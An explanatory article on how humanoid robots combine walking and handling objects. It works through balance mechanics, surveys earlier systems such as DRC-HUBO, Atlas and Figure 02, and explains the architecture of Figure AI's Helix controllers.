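# Unifying Locomotion and Manipulation in Figure AI's Helix 02

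## Why lifting and stepping affect each other

Helix 02 is a control system for humanoid robots that the American company Figure released on 27 January 2026. It uses cameras, touch sensors and the robot's sense of its own posture to move the legs, torso, arms and fingers together, so the robot can walk and handle objects as one behaviour. In the accompanying demonstration, a robot empties and refills a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*).

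Robots could walk and handle objects long before Helix 02, but combining the two is hard. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's announcement, explains why: "Lift something and your balance changes; step forward and your reach changes." Nearly everything public about Helix 02 comes from Figure, which published no error rates or number of attempts, as The Decoder observed in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. But this claim follows from ordinary mechanics, so it doesn't depend on trusting the company. A few worked numbers show how large both effects are.

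Roboticists call the combination of moving around and handling objects loco-manipulation. Figure defines it as the ability to move and manipulate objects "as a single, continuous behavior". *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a survey of the field (Gu, Li et al., 2025), uses the word a little more loosely, for tasks in which a robot moves itself and an object at the same time. Figure's stricter sense is the one that matters for Helix 02. The survey reserves the term "whole-body" for robots that use any surface they have, such as a chest or a hip as well as a hand, so a robot can do loco-manipulation with its hands alone.

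### How a robot gets its movements

A humanoid is a robot built roughly like a person, typically with a torso, two arms and two legs. Each independent way it can move, usually one joint, is called a degree of freedom. The Tiangong 2.0 Pro, a 1.73 m humanoid from Beijing, has 42, including those in its hands.

A controller is a program that turns a goal into commands for the motors that move the robot's joints, many times a second. Often the command is a joint target, the position a joint should reach at a given moment. Engineers can write a controller from the equations of motion or train one. A trained controller is called a policy, a learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Its inputs nearly always include proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joint positions and body motion.

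Researchers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and training adjusts the policy towards higher scores. For humanoids this mostly happens in simulation, where falls do no damage, and researchers then copy the trained policy onto a physical robot. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded examples. Many of these come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records its sensor readings and actions. Gu and colleagues consider reinforcement learning without demonstrations often too inefficient for tasks that mix walking and handling objects, because the robot has many joints and rarely reaches a rewarded outcome by chance.

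A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a natural-language instruction into robot actions. Figure used that term when it announced the first version, *Helix*, which controlled only the upper body.

### What a load does to balance

Take a robot of 60 kg, standing still with its centre of mass directly above its ankles. (This robot is an illustration, here and in the worked numbers that follow; it does not describe any Figure machine.) The centre of mass is the point at which the weight of the robot, with anything it holds, balances. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, writes it as the average position of all the parts, weighted by their masses. If the robot now takes a 5 kg box and holds it 0.5 m in front of its ankles, the average becomes

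(60 × 0 + 5 × 0.5) / 65 ≈ 0.038 m.

The combined centre of mass has moved forward by 3.8 cm.

A robot's feet can push on the floor but cannot pull on it. Their upward pushes add up to a single push at one point, the centre of pressure, which always lies inside the support polygon, the area enclosed by the robot's points of contact with the floor. According to the handbook chapter *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, a robot can stand still on a flat floor only if its centre of pressure is directly below its centre of mass. Once the centre of mass passes the edge of the polygon, no combination of pushes can hold the robot in that posture, and it starts to tip over the edge of its foot.

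Suppose the toes reach 15 cm in front of the ankles and the heels 7 cm behind. A forward shift of 3.8 cm still leaves a margin of about 11 cm, so the robot can stand and hold the box without losing balance. But the shift has reduced the margin, and walking reduces it much further. When the robot lifts one foot, the support polygon shrinks to a single sole, perhaps 10 cm wide. Holding the same box 0.4 m out to one side moves the centre of mass 3.1 cm sideways, and the edge of that sole is only 5 cm from its middle.

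Gu and colleagues write that loco-manipulation is harder for humanoids than for four-legged robots because of these two features, a small area of support and a high centre of mass. To cope with this, they write, most earlier studies of walking kept the upper body upright and considered only the legs, while most studies of table-top handling kept the legs still and treated any force on the arms as a disturbance for the legs to resist.

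### What motion adds

A moving robot needs one more term. Suppose that its centre of mass stays at a constant height z above a flat floor, and that the body does not begin to spin. The floor pushes up with a force mg, which carries the weight, and horizontally with a force ma, which produces the acceleration a. Together those forces have to point straight at the centre of mass, or they would set the body turning. So the line from the pressure point p up to the centre of mass leans in the same ratio as the forces: (x − p) / z = a / g, where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Rearranged, this is

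p = x − (z/g)a.

Here p is the point on the floor where the feet must push. Roboticists call this model the linear inverted pendulum because it treats the robot as a weight on top of a stick that pivots at p. Tedrake stresses that p and the acceleration each determine the other.

With z = 0.9 m and a = 1 m/s², a gentle change of speed, p moves about 9 cm backward when the robot sets off and the same distance forward when it brakes. When the robot brakes at that rate with empty hands, p is 9 cm ahead of its ankles and 6 cm short of its toes. With the box in its hands, p is 13 cm ahead of its ankles and 2 cm short of its toes. The box therefore lowers the hardest braking that the planted feet can support from about 1.6 to 1.2 m/s². It raises the limit for setting off from about 0.8 to 1.2 m/s², because the weight in front moves p farther from the heels. A leg controller that doesn't account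 for the box will misjudge both limits.

Speed also matters, even before the robot brakes. The handbook chapter defines a capture point, the spot where the pendulum model could bring the centre of mass to rest. Its distance ahead of the centre of mass is the speed multiplied by √(z/g), which is about 0.3 seconds for this robot. At 0.5 m/s the capture point is 15 cm ahead, right at the toes, so the empty-handed robot can only just stop without another step. With the box, it can do so only at speeds up to about 0.37 m/s. Above that speed it has to step or use the chapter's other remedy, changing its angular momentum, for instance by swinging its arms. It can't swing them freely while holding a stack of plates. Once the centre of mass moves ahead of every point where the feet can push, the gap soon doubles about every fifth of a second, so the robot has little time to choose between these remedies.

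An experiment at New York University shows that keeping the centre of pressure inside the polygon is not enough to prevent a fall. In *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass*, Song, Peng and Kim (2026) had a humanoid, 51 cm tall and weighing 3.5 kg, rise from a squat while holding 0.6 kg. They tested two plans for the movement. One required the centre of pressure to stay within the middle 91% of the foot. The other required the robot to reach its standing pose in a position and at a speed from which their whole-body model could still come to rest. The robot fell under the first plan, in simulation and in reality, because it reached the top with a motion it could no longer stop, even though the planned centre of pressure had stayed well within its limits. Under the second plan, it stood up and stayed up.

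Song and colleagues also computed how large a push the robot could absorb with different loads. Balance improved as the load increased up to what they call the critical mass, then got worse. The critical mass was 1.2 kg, about a third of the robot's weight, with the feet side by side, and 0.6 kg with one foot half a foot-length ahead. The load works much like a tightrope walker's pole, giving the body more momentum to push against until the motors reach their limits. This does not contradict the 60 kg example, because the load helps only after the robot has adjusted its pose to put the combined centre of mass over the middle of its support, as it had in these calculations. The proportions come from one small robot and probably do not apply to a full-size one.

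Some objects, such as doors and trolleys, push back horizontally on the hands. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulations Pattern Generation and Stabilization Control* (Murooka, Chappellet and colleagues, 2025) extends the pendulum relation to cover any force on the hands. A vertical force both rescales and shifts the pressure point, while a horizontal force shifts it by an amount that grows with the height of the hands. Treating the 5 kg box as a downward force on the hands gives the same 3.8 cm shift as before. A trolley that resists with 50 newtons at a height of 1 m moves the 60 kg robot's pressure point back by about 8.5 cm, which is more than twice the effect of the box and puts the point behind the robot's heels if it has not leaned into the push.

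The force on the hands also usually differs at least slightly from the planned force. Murooka and colleagues' controller compensates in two ways at once. It shifts the pressure under the soles, which is quick but limited by the size of the foot, and it moves the whole body, which can absorb a larger error but takes longer. Unexpected resistance against an arm therefore changes the whole robot's posture.

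### What a step does to reach

The hand's position in the room is the position of the body plus the position of the hand relative to the body. An arm controller sets only the hand's position relative to the body. If the robot leans 2° at the ankles, shoulders at a height of 1.4 m move 1.4 m × sin 2°, or about 5 cm. The hands move with them, far enough to miss the handle of a mug, even though no arm joint has moved.

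Balance and reach affect each other. Suppose the robot holding the box leans backward to bring its centre of mass back over its ankles. It needs to lean about 2.4°, which moves its shoulders back about 6 cm. To keep the box where it was, the arms must stretch forward by nearly as much, and that moves the centre of mass forward again. These corrections settle only if a controller computes them together or repeats them fast enough.

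Steps also disturb the robot's view, because the cameras are mounted on its body. A 2° tilt of the head shifts the apparent position of a cup 1 m away by about 3.5 cm. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s moves 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a position taken from an image that old is off by 5 cm unless the controller corrects for the motion.

Stepping also shakes the hands, because each footfall sends a jolt up through the legs and torso. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Hold My Beer* on the Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use. With the manufacturer's own controller, stepping in place gave the hand an average acceleration of around 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity and more than ten times the human level. In *SteadyTray*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated G1 carry loose objects on a tray. A policy trained to walk with a level tray, but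 with no information about the object on it, succeeded in 47.4% of runs at varying walking speeds. Adding a module that tracked the object and corrected the whole body's movements raised success to as much as 96.9%. Keeping the tray level was evidently not enough to keep objects upright; the robot also had to respond to how they moved.

### Three questions about any such robot

Designs deal with these effects differently. They vary in what commands the legs, whether walking ends before handling begins, and whether engineers wrote the coordination between arms and legs or the robot learned it.

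A robot's legs usually receive a velocity command that sets forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a separate controller chooses the leg movements. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MotionWAM*, point out that almost all autonomous systems of this kind send detailed joint targets to the arms but only coarse commands of speed, height and orientation to the legs. The legs can then move the robot around and keep it upright, but these commands can't direct them to press a pedal or kick a ball. *STRIDER* (2026) identifies a different problem, which is that continuous walking commands give little direct control over where the feet end up, even though their final position determines how much support the robot has while it works. It adds commands for exact footholds. Another option is to send the legs detailed targets, as the arms already get, which is how Figure describes Helix 02.

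Stopping before using the hands simplifies the mechanics. Once the robot stands still, the acceleration term vanishes, the capture point returns to the centre of mass, and the cameras stop moving, so the robot only has to deal with the load. But stopping takes time and adds transitions that can go wrong. Figure describes traditional robots as using a state machine, a hand-written list of stages, to walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp and walk again. Robots can also combine walking and manipulation to different degrees. Carrying a box across a room is much easier than grasping one in mid-stride, because a carried box stays roughly fixed relative to the body, while a shelf moves relative to it as the robot walks.

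Controllers differ in how much of the coordination their designers specify. Murooka and colleagues wrote equations for the effect of the hands on the feet into their controller. A policy can instead learn the same dependence from simulated trials or recorded movement.

A robot can walk and move its arms at the same time even when separate controllers drive its arms and legs. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (Fu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such robot, the 74 kg Tiangong 2.0 Pro, which carries 5 kg boxes through a replica of a factory. A learned policy drives the twelve leg joints, following commands for speed and body height. Alongside it, a separate program finds the box with a depth camera, looks up a predefined grasp and calculates the arm movements. The leg policy does not control the arms, but it receives their joint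 positions, and another network uses the robot's recent motion to estimate the disturbance from the load. During training, the researchers moved the simulated arms at random, weakly at first and then more strongly, while the leg policy learned to cope. The trained robot walks with its load and crouches to set it down. The paper gives no success rate for the physical runs, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how reliably.

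Li and colleagues split the body as well, and their robot carries drinks while it walks. One learned policy moves the arms 100 times a second, and another moves the legs and waist 50 times a second. Both receive the same readings from the whole body. The robots of Murooka and colleagues also move objects while walking, but they use planned footsteps and written equations. None of these three systems has a single network that controls the whole body, but all of them use the hands while the feet are moving.

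A single network trained on teleoperated examples tends to copy the operators' habits. If they always stopped walking before they reached for something, the robot will probably stop too, even though no code requires it. A video can therefore show whether a robot kept walking while it used its hands when it was filmed, but not what kind of command its legs received or whether a rule or a trained network decided when to step. To learn that, an outsider needs a published method or has to take the developer's word.

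## Robots that stop walking before they use their hands

Some robots stop walking before they use their hands because their engineers programmed them to, usually by making the stop one stage of a state machine. The robot is in one stage at a time and moves on only when a programmed condition is met. If the condition isn't met, another rule makes the robot wait, go back a stage or call a person.

### The cycle, stage by stage

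For a robot that fetches a box from a table, the rules might look like this:

| Stage | What stays fixed | Check before the next stage | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | The arms, in a carrying pose | The box is within reach | Plan more steps |
| Stop | The chosen final footholds | Both feet are flat on the floor and the body has almost no speed | Take another step to regain balance |
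| Stabilise | Both feet | The swaying has died down and a fresh scan still shows the box within reach | Wait, or step again |
| Reach | Both feet | The hand is at the planned grasp and has met no unexpected force | Freeze the arm, withdraw it and scan again |
| Grasp | Both feet and the wrist | The sensors in the hand register a firm grip | Open the hand and retry, or call an operator |
| Walk again | The arms, now around the box | The robot can shift its weight onto one foot without tipping | Keep both feet down and lower the box |

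Robots at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, used several of these checks. To open a door, DRC-HUBO, a humanoid from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), scanned for the knob and tested whether its arm could reach it. If not, it moved closer and scanned again. After gripping and turning the knob, it used a force sensor in its wrist to check whether the grip had held and whether the door opened by pushing or pulling. The program that calculated its joint angles had one mode that solved for the legs while the upper body stayed fixed, and another that solved for the upper body while the feet stayed fixed.

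*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a check that prevented a likely fall by their Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. As the robot sidestepped through a doorway in rehearsal, the cage around its head caught on the frame. The controller detected an unexpected sideways force, delayed lifting the next foot and stopped the robot with both feet on the ground so that an operator could take over.

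Each cycle has five handovers between stages, so a chore with 20 cycles has 100 handovers. If each handover works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the robot notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, the chance rises to 96%. A long sequence of stages can therefore still be reliable, but it becomes brittle when no check detects a failure or nobody has written a recovery for it.

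The pauses add up too. If a robot takes three seconds to stop, settle and set off again, stopping once to pick up each object and once to put it down adds two minutes over 20 objects.

### What a still body makes easier

While both feet stay planted, the support polygon doesn't change, so the program can calculate the limits on the centre of pressure once and check every arm movement against them.

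Standing still also helps the robot see. DRC-HUBO built up a three-dimensional picture by using a motor to swivel a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances along one line at a time. If the robot walks during the sweep, each line is measured from a slightly different place, and the picture smears unless software corrects for the motion.

When the robot's body is in a known place, a planner can also work out the arm's whole path and check it for collisions before any joint moves. KAIST's engineers went further and did much of this work in advance. For turning a valve, they calculated the best stopping place for each hand in each of three postures. For cutting a hole in a wall, they prepared a table of the points the arm could reach.

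A team can rehearse six arrangements until it trusts them, and a safety assessor can examine each one. But a robot that might grasp at any point in its stride has too many possible arrangements to rehearse or examine individually.

### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Twenty-three teams took part. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators supervised from a distance, and no robot had a safety line. A team that had to rescue its robot waited at least ten minutes before continuing the run, so a fall took far more time than a cautious pause.

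DRC-HUBO won by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Two other robots also completed all eight, in 50:26 and 55:15. In *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Jun Ho Oh, who led the KAIST team, told IEEE Spectrum that when a walking robot gets one thing wrong, "the result is catastrophic". So he put powered wheels on the robot's knees and casters on its feet. To switch to wheels, the robot lowers itself, keeping its balance, until the knee wheels touch the floor. It then turns its feet upright so the casters can roll, and slackens its hip and knee joints so they work as a suspension. The four wheels enclose a larger support polygon than the feet do.

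IEEE Spectrum reported that in the winning run, the robot opened the door on its knees and was going through it in under two minutes. It also turned the valve on its knees, in about three minutes. Cutting the wall took about 11 minutes. The surprise task, moving a plug from one socket to another, took the longest, at 13 and a half minutes, partly because the robot missed the socket and had to correct itself. The robot had to stand for this task because the socket was high. It knelt again to plough through the rubble in under five minutes, then stood to climb the stairs in under seven. Because the mistake with the plug added time, these figures don't show how much faster the wheels made the robot.

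At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots fell 14 times in official runs on the first day and 12 times on the second. Only CHIMP, a robot with legs and tracks, got up without help. KAIST's engineers considered a fall impossible in wheel mode, but *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* lists their robot among those that almost fell. For that review, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected many teams' accounts of their errors and studied the videos. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. Operators made many of the mistakes, including major ones in each of the top six teams.

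The contest was slow, but separating walking from handling doesn't explain all 44 minutes. In informal tests, a person of ordinary fitness completed the tasks in about two minutes. Popular Science complained that the winning robot spent most of its time on the course "doing nothing", but much of that waiting had little to do with balance. Operators needed time to study scans and mark targets, and during the indoor tasks DARPA deliberately cut the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time.

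Atkeson's own team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, traded speed for caution more directly. Its Atlas robot took a 40 cm step every four seconds, or 0.1 m/s, although it could walk reliably at 0.4 m/s. The slow pace let operators pause it at any point. The robot scored 14 of a possible 16 points over two runs, and Atkeson and colleagues report that theirs was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a rescue. One of the robot's runs finished only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

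Atkeson and colleagues, however, expect a faster gait to be more robust than a slow one on a flat floor with few obstacles, provided that sensing and planning are fast enough. They point out that a slow walker has to control the pressure under one foot for seconds at a time, while a faster one can correct an error by choosing where to put its next foot.

### Whole-body control by optimisation

Figure says traditional robotics separates locomotion and manipulation into distinct controllers joined by state machines. Atkeson's robot partly fits that description. It had separate controllers for walking and handling objects, and the one for handling objects was built on the assumption that both feet were on the ground. However, each controller relied on a lower-level calculation that covered the whole body.

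That calculation starts from the equation of motion for the entire robot:

M q̈ + h = Sτ + Jᵀf

q̈ stands for the accelerations of the body and all the joints, M for the robot's masses and how they are distributed, and h for the effects of gravity and of motion already under way. On the other side of the equation, τ stands for the motor torques and f for the forces at the contacts, such as the soles. S converts the torques, and Jᵀ the forces, into their effects on each joint and on the body.

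At each instant the controller looks for the accelerations, torques and contact forces that best match what the planner wants, for example a certain movement of the right hand and of the centre of mass. It measures the mismatch for each goal, squares it, multiplies it by a weight that reflects the goal's importance and adds up the results. It then finds the smallest total that obeys the equation and a set of limits:

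- A planted foot must not accelerate.
- The floor can push a foot up but cannot pull it down, and friction limits the sideways force.
- The centre of pressure must stay inside the soles.
- No motor may exceed its maximum torque.

A problem with squared penalties and linear limits is called a quadratic program, and computers can solve one of this size hundreds of times a second. Because the hand and the feet appear in the same equation, reaching forward automatically changes the leg forces that the controller commands.

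The method needs a good estimate of any load. When the 60 kg robot from the previous section carries its 5 kg box, the feet have to support 638 newtons, centred 3.8 cm ahead of the ankles. If the model leaves out the box, the controller plans for 589 newtons centred on the ankles. The ankle torque is then about 24.5 newton-metres too small, and the robot begins to pitch forward until some other correction takes effect. Atkeson's team therefore added an estimator, which compared the actual motion of the centre of mass with a pendulum model's prediction and treated the difference as an outside force. They report that, with the estimator, the robot could walk while dragging a cable or pushing through a spring-loaded door.

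The controller also needs an accurate list of contacts. When a foot lands or a hand touches a wall, the limits change immediately, and the solution can change too. In an early version of the Atlas controller, such changes made the commands jump, which could make the robot shake. The team addressed this by always keeping every possible contact in the problem and phasing each one in or out over a short period. Even so, Atkeson and colleagues write that programmers generally avoided extra contacts. No robot at the Finals held the stair rail or steadied itself against a wall, although leaning on something makes balance mechanically easier.

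Although the mathematics could already handle arms and legs together, robots still stopped, partly because the calculation covered only a single instant. Plans for the next few steps came from a much simpler model that treated the robot as a point mass, which left out ankle limits and the possibility of knees locking straight. Computers of the time were too slow to replan with the full model. Models of the hardware were also inaccurate, because friction, heat, worn parts and flexing limbs all change how a robot responds. Even small errors could cause trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice, and another team's robot fell after a 4 cm error in the estimated height of the ground. Standing still removes some of these errors and gives an operator time to deal with the rest.

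Figure is therefore right that such systems stop walking before they use their hands, and the Finals support its complaint that they are slow and brittle. Its description would be misleading if taken to mean that earlier controllers ignored how arms and legs affect each other. Model-based control also does not require a robot to stop, as the robots of Murooka and colleagues show.

### Figure 02 at BMW

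Figure's own earlier robot offers a more recent case, with a repetitive job and a fixed deadline. Figure 02 worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture for welding. Conventional robot arms then did the welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* sets out what the job required:

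| Measure | Requirement or target |
|---|---|
| Complete cycle, three parts | 84 seconds |
| Loading, once the fixture door has opened | 37 seconds |
| Cycles with all three parts correctly placed | More than 99% per shift |
| Human interventions | None per shift |
| Placement | Within 5 mm, in 2 seconds |

These are requirements and targets, not results. Figure published no success rate or count of interventions. It did publish totals of more than 90,000 parts, 1,250 hours of running time and an estimated 1.2 million steps over more than 200 miles. BMW Group confirms the job and says the work contributed to more than 30,000 cars over ten months, but it gives no success rate either.

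At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages 150 seconds per cycle, nearly twice the required 84. The running time may include tests and waiting for the production line, so we can't tell from this average whether the robot met the requirement. In November 2024, BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) relayed a claim of up to 1,000 placements a day, which is also inconclusive because it is a best case, not an average.

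By the same arithmetic, the robot took about 40 steps and covered roughly 11 metres per cycle, so walking was a substantial part of the job. It is less clear whether the robot stood still while placing the parts. The 2° lean from the previous section would move the hands by ten times the permitted error, so the robot had a strong reason to steady itself first. Figure mentions "rapid, accurate foot placement", which would suit a robot that steps to a chosen spot and then works from it. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, which introduced the next robot's job at the plant, called the old work "classic pick-and-place" and stressed that Figure 03 handles parts while stepping. Figure 02 therefore probably did stop, but neither company says so. They also don't say what commanded its legs or whether engineers wrote the sequence by hand.

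### Why a balancing robot has no simple off switch

When someone presses the emergency stop on a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, the motors lose power, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid on two feet may fall, and it will collapse if its joints go limp. Locking the joints may keep it upright if it was standing squarely on both feet, but it will probably topple if it was in mid-stride. A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor can release up to about 530 joules in a fall, as much as a 5 kg box dropped from nearly 11 metres.

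A walking robot may need to take another step or two to stop safely, with its motors, sensors and computer all working, whereas a robot standing on both feet can halt its arms at once and keep balancing. Atkeson's team built its safety system around that difference. While the Atlas used its hands, the controller tracked the capture point, corrected for outside forces, and checked whether the point was within a safe region inside the support polygon. If the point left that region, the controller cancelled the arm movements and froze the robot's pose, but the balance program kept running. At the Finals, a forearm failed as the robot began to cut the wall, which wedged the drill in place and pushed the robot backward. The freeze stopped the fall, and an operator recovered the robot.

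The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which came second, used a simpler version. Its operators heard beeps when the capture point was about 2 cm off, and at 4 cm the arms stopped automatically. Atkeson and colleagues report that this prevented some falls when the robot pushed too hard against a wall or a fixed object. A robot that is standing still can push itself over with its arms, but while it stands still, stopping the arms is a safe response that takes effect immediately.

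The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is still drafting safety rules for such machines. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting began in July 2025. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so it must go through further drafts and votes before publication. Part 2 will cover fitting these robots into particular workplaces.

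The draft's published scope does not require a robot to stand still before it uses its hands. It excludes homes and covers only workplaces that restrict or bar public access. For household robots, it refers to ISO 13482. ISO lists the new edition of that standard as a final draft awaiting approval.

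## The first Helix: learned control of the upper body only

The first Helix, which Figure announced in February 2025, replaced hand-written stages of reaching and grasping with trained networks for the upper body only. It could control the robot's wrists, fingers and gaze but had no output for the legs, so walking needed a separate controller.

### Two networks at different speeds

Helix combines a large vision-language model with a small policy. Large vision-language models learn from images and text on the internet and can recognise a toy cactus as a "desert item", but they process each image too slowly to steer a moving hand. Small policies are fast enough, but they usually work only on what they were trained on.

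| | System 2 | System 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | 7 billion | 80 million |
| Rate | 7–9 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Input | Camera image, wrist and finger positions, instruction in words | The same image and positions, plus the latent vector |
| Output | A latent vector | Movement commands for the upper body |

Given the instruction "Pick up the desert item", System 2 combines the words with the image and the robot's posture, and compresses what matters for the task into one latent vector. System 1 is a transformer, a network that relates each item in its input to the others. Its input includes this vector and the features it extracts from the image, so the instruction can affect how it uses everything in view. In Figure's example, the robot chose the cactus and used the nearer hand.

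The two networks run on separate processors inside the robot. System 2 repeatedly overwrites the vector in shared memory, and System 1 uses the latest version, issuing 22 to 29 commands per update. If System 2 runs at 8 Hz and takes the whole interval to process one image, the vector describes a scene between 0.125 and 0.25 seconds old. A cup sliding at 0.4 m/s moves 5 to 10 cm in that time, so System 1 has to locate objects from its own, newer images.

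System 1 originally sent 200 commands a second but took in new input less often. According to Figure's *Scaling Helix*, it read the robot's state and produced a short series of movements, called an action chunk, before taking in new input. Figure did not publish the length of a chunk.

### How Helix learned

Figure recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation with several operators and robots. It then used another vision-language model to label each clip with an instruction someone might have given the robot.

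Training used a regression loss, which measures how far the network's commands are from the operator's. Figure doesn't give the formula, but a typical one is the average of (a − a\*)², where a is the network's command and a\* is the operator's. Training adjusts System 1 to reduce this loss. Because System 2's latent vector feeds into System 1, training also adjusts System 2 to produce vectors that lead to better movements.

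A loss like this can go wrong when operators do the same job in different ways. If half of them pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the command with the smallest average squared error goes straight through the cup. This may be one reason consistent examples mattered so much when Figure trained Helix to sort packages. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports significant improvements from getting operators to use the same techniques. Figure also removed slow and failed examples, and the selected data gave 40% higher throughput than a set 50% larger.

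Figure also prepared System 1 for the delay between the layers by adding a time offset between the two networks' inputs in training, matched to the delay it expected in use. If both networks trained on images from the same instant, System 1 would learn to rely on an up-to-date vector, which it never gets on a real robot.

### The 35 degrees of freedom

Figure says that Helix controls 35 degrees of freedom, made up of:

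- the desired pose of each wrist, meaning its position and orientation;
- the bending of the fingers and their movement from side to side;
- the orientation of the torso;
- the orientation of the head.

Figure doesn't say how the 35 divide among these. A pose normally takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so the wrists probably account for 12, leaving 23 for the fingers, torso and head. None of the 35 is a leg joint or a walking command. A wrist pose doesn't specify the shoulder and elbow angles, so some other program must have worked those out.

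Controlling the torso and head already gave Helix a small version of the problem that walking creates. If the robot's hand is 5 cm short of a glass and its shoulders are half a metre above its waist, leaning forward by about 6° brings the glass within reach. The lean also tips the camera by 6°, so a glass 1 m away appears to shift by about 10 cm. A controller that treated this shift as movement of the glass would send the hand to the wrong place. Raising the head to compensate changes the view again. Each correction changes the information used for the next, and if corrections arrive late, the robot can overshoot and start to sway.

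Figure acknowledges that such feedback loops have historically caused instability. Its February video shows a robot following its hands with its head while adjusting its torso to reach, which suggests that Helix had learned to manage these loops, at least in those scenes.

Leaning also affects balance. If half the mass of the 60 kg robot from earlier is above the waist, centred 30 cm above it, a 20° lean moves the robot's centre of mass forward by about 5 cm, more than the 5 kg box did. Helix could command the lean but had no control of the ankles to counter it. Figure didn't say in its announcement what kept the robot upright.

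### Knowing when a task is finished

System 1 also output an estimate of how much of the task it had completed. Figure calls this "percentage task completion" and treats it as an artificial action because it doesn't move the robot. Figure doesn't explain how it labelled the training clips. The simplest method would be to use elapsed time, so that the point five seconds into a ten-second clip is labelled 50%.

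The estimate makes it easier to chain behaviours. When it approaches 100% for "open the drawer", the robot can receive its next instruction, perhaps "put the cookies in the drawer". Helix learned from examples what the end of a task looks like, so it doesn't need the hand-written check that a state machine does. Someone or something still had to choose the order of the instructions, but Figure doesn't say who or what.

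A learned estimate can also be wrong. If a network is trained mostly on successful clips, its estimate might show the task as complete when the drawer is stuck half open. Figure did not publish how often the estimate was right.

### What Figure measured

For the February model, Figure reports that robots successfully handled thousands of unfamiliar objects in "systematic testing", but it gives no success rate. Its best measurements come from package sorting, in which the robot turns each package barcode-down for a scanner. As demonstrations increased from 10 to 60 hours, the time per package fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds, and the share of packages oriented correctly rose from 88.2% to 94.4%.

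Figure's headline results are 4.05 seconds per package and a success rate of about 95%, but its breakdown doesn't show one version achieving both. The 4.05-second time came from a larger network, for which Figure reports only that accuracy stayed above 92%. At that speed, the robot handles almost 890 packages an hour, and an error rate just under 8% would leave about 70 of them facing the wrong way.

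The conveyor belt brings the packages to the robot, so the job provides little evidence about walking. It does show that Figure had begun to deal with how the arms affect balance. Figure added force readings to System 1's input and found that the robot then controlled how hard it pushed on its surroundings, which helped it avoid losing balance. Figure also added a history of recent hand, torso and head positions, but mentions no leg readings. System 1 could therefore help the robot stay upright by pushing less, but it could not command a step or a wider stance.

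Another result suggests why arms are easier to control this way than legs. Figure could play System 1's action chunks faster than the operators had moved, a technique it calls "Sport Mode". Speed-ups of up to 50% worked well, but beyond that, movements became too imprecise and people often had to reset the system. Squeezing a movement into 80% of its original time multiplies every acceleration by 1/0.8², or about 1.56. Arms can often tolerate this if the body beneath them is steady. A walking robot's accelerations determine where its feet must push on the floor, so speeding up a recorded stride could easily make the robot fall.

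### The separate walking controller

In March 2025, a month after Helix, Figure introduced a walking controller learned through reinforcement learning instead of from recorded teleoperation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how Figure trained one policy to control thousands of simulated Figure 02 robots at once, collecting years of simulated experience in a few hours.

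Part of the reward was for imitating reference recordings of human walking. The robot scored better if it landed on its heel, pushed off with its toes and swung its arms in time with its legs. Other terms rewarded it for matching the commanded velocity, saving power and coping with disturbances. Figure doesn't publish the formulas. A common velocity reward is

r = exp(−(v − v\*)² / σ²),

where v is the robot's actual velocity, v\* is the command and σ sets how strict the reward is. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a perfect match scores 1, an error of 0.1 m/s scores 0.96 and an error of 0.5 m/s scores 0.37. Nothing in this term depends on whether the hands can reach an object when the robot arrives.

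Figure used domain randomisation to prepare the policy for real robots. Each simulated robot had slightly different physical properties, and training included varied terrain, changes in how the motors responded, trips, slips and shoves. A policy that handles these variations is more likely to work on a real robot, which matches none of the simulated ones exactly. On the physical robot, a torque controller running about a thousand times a second corrected for inaccuracies in the simulated motor behaviour.

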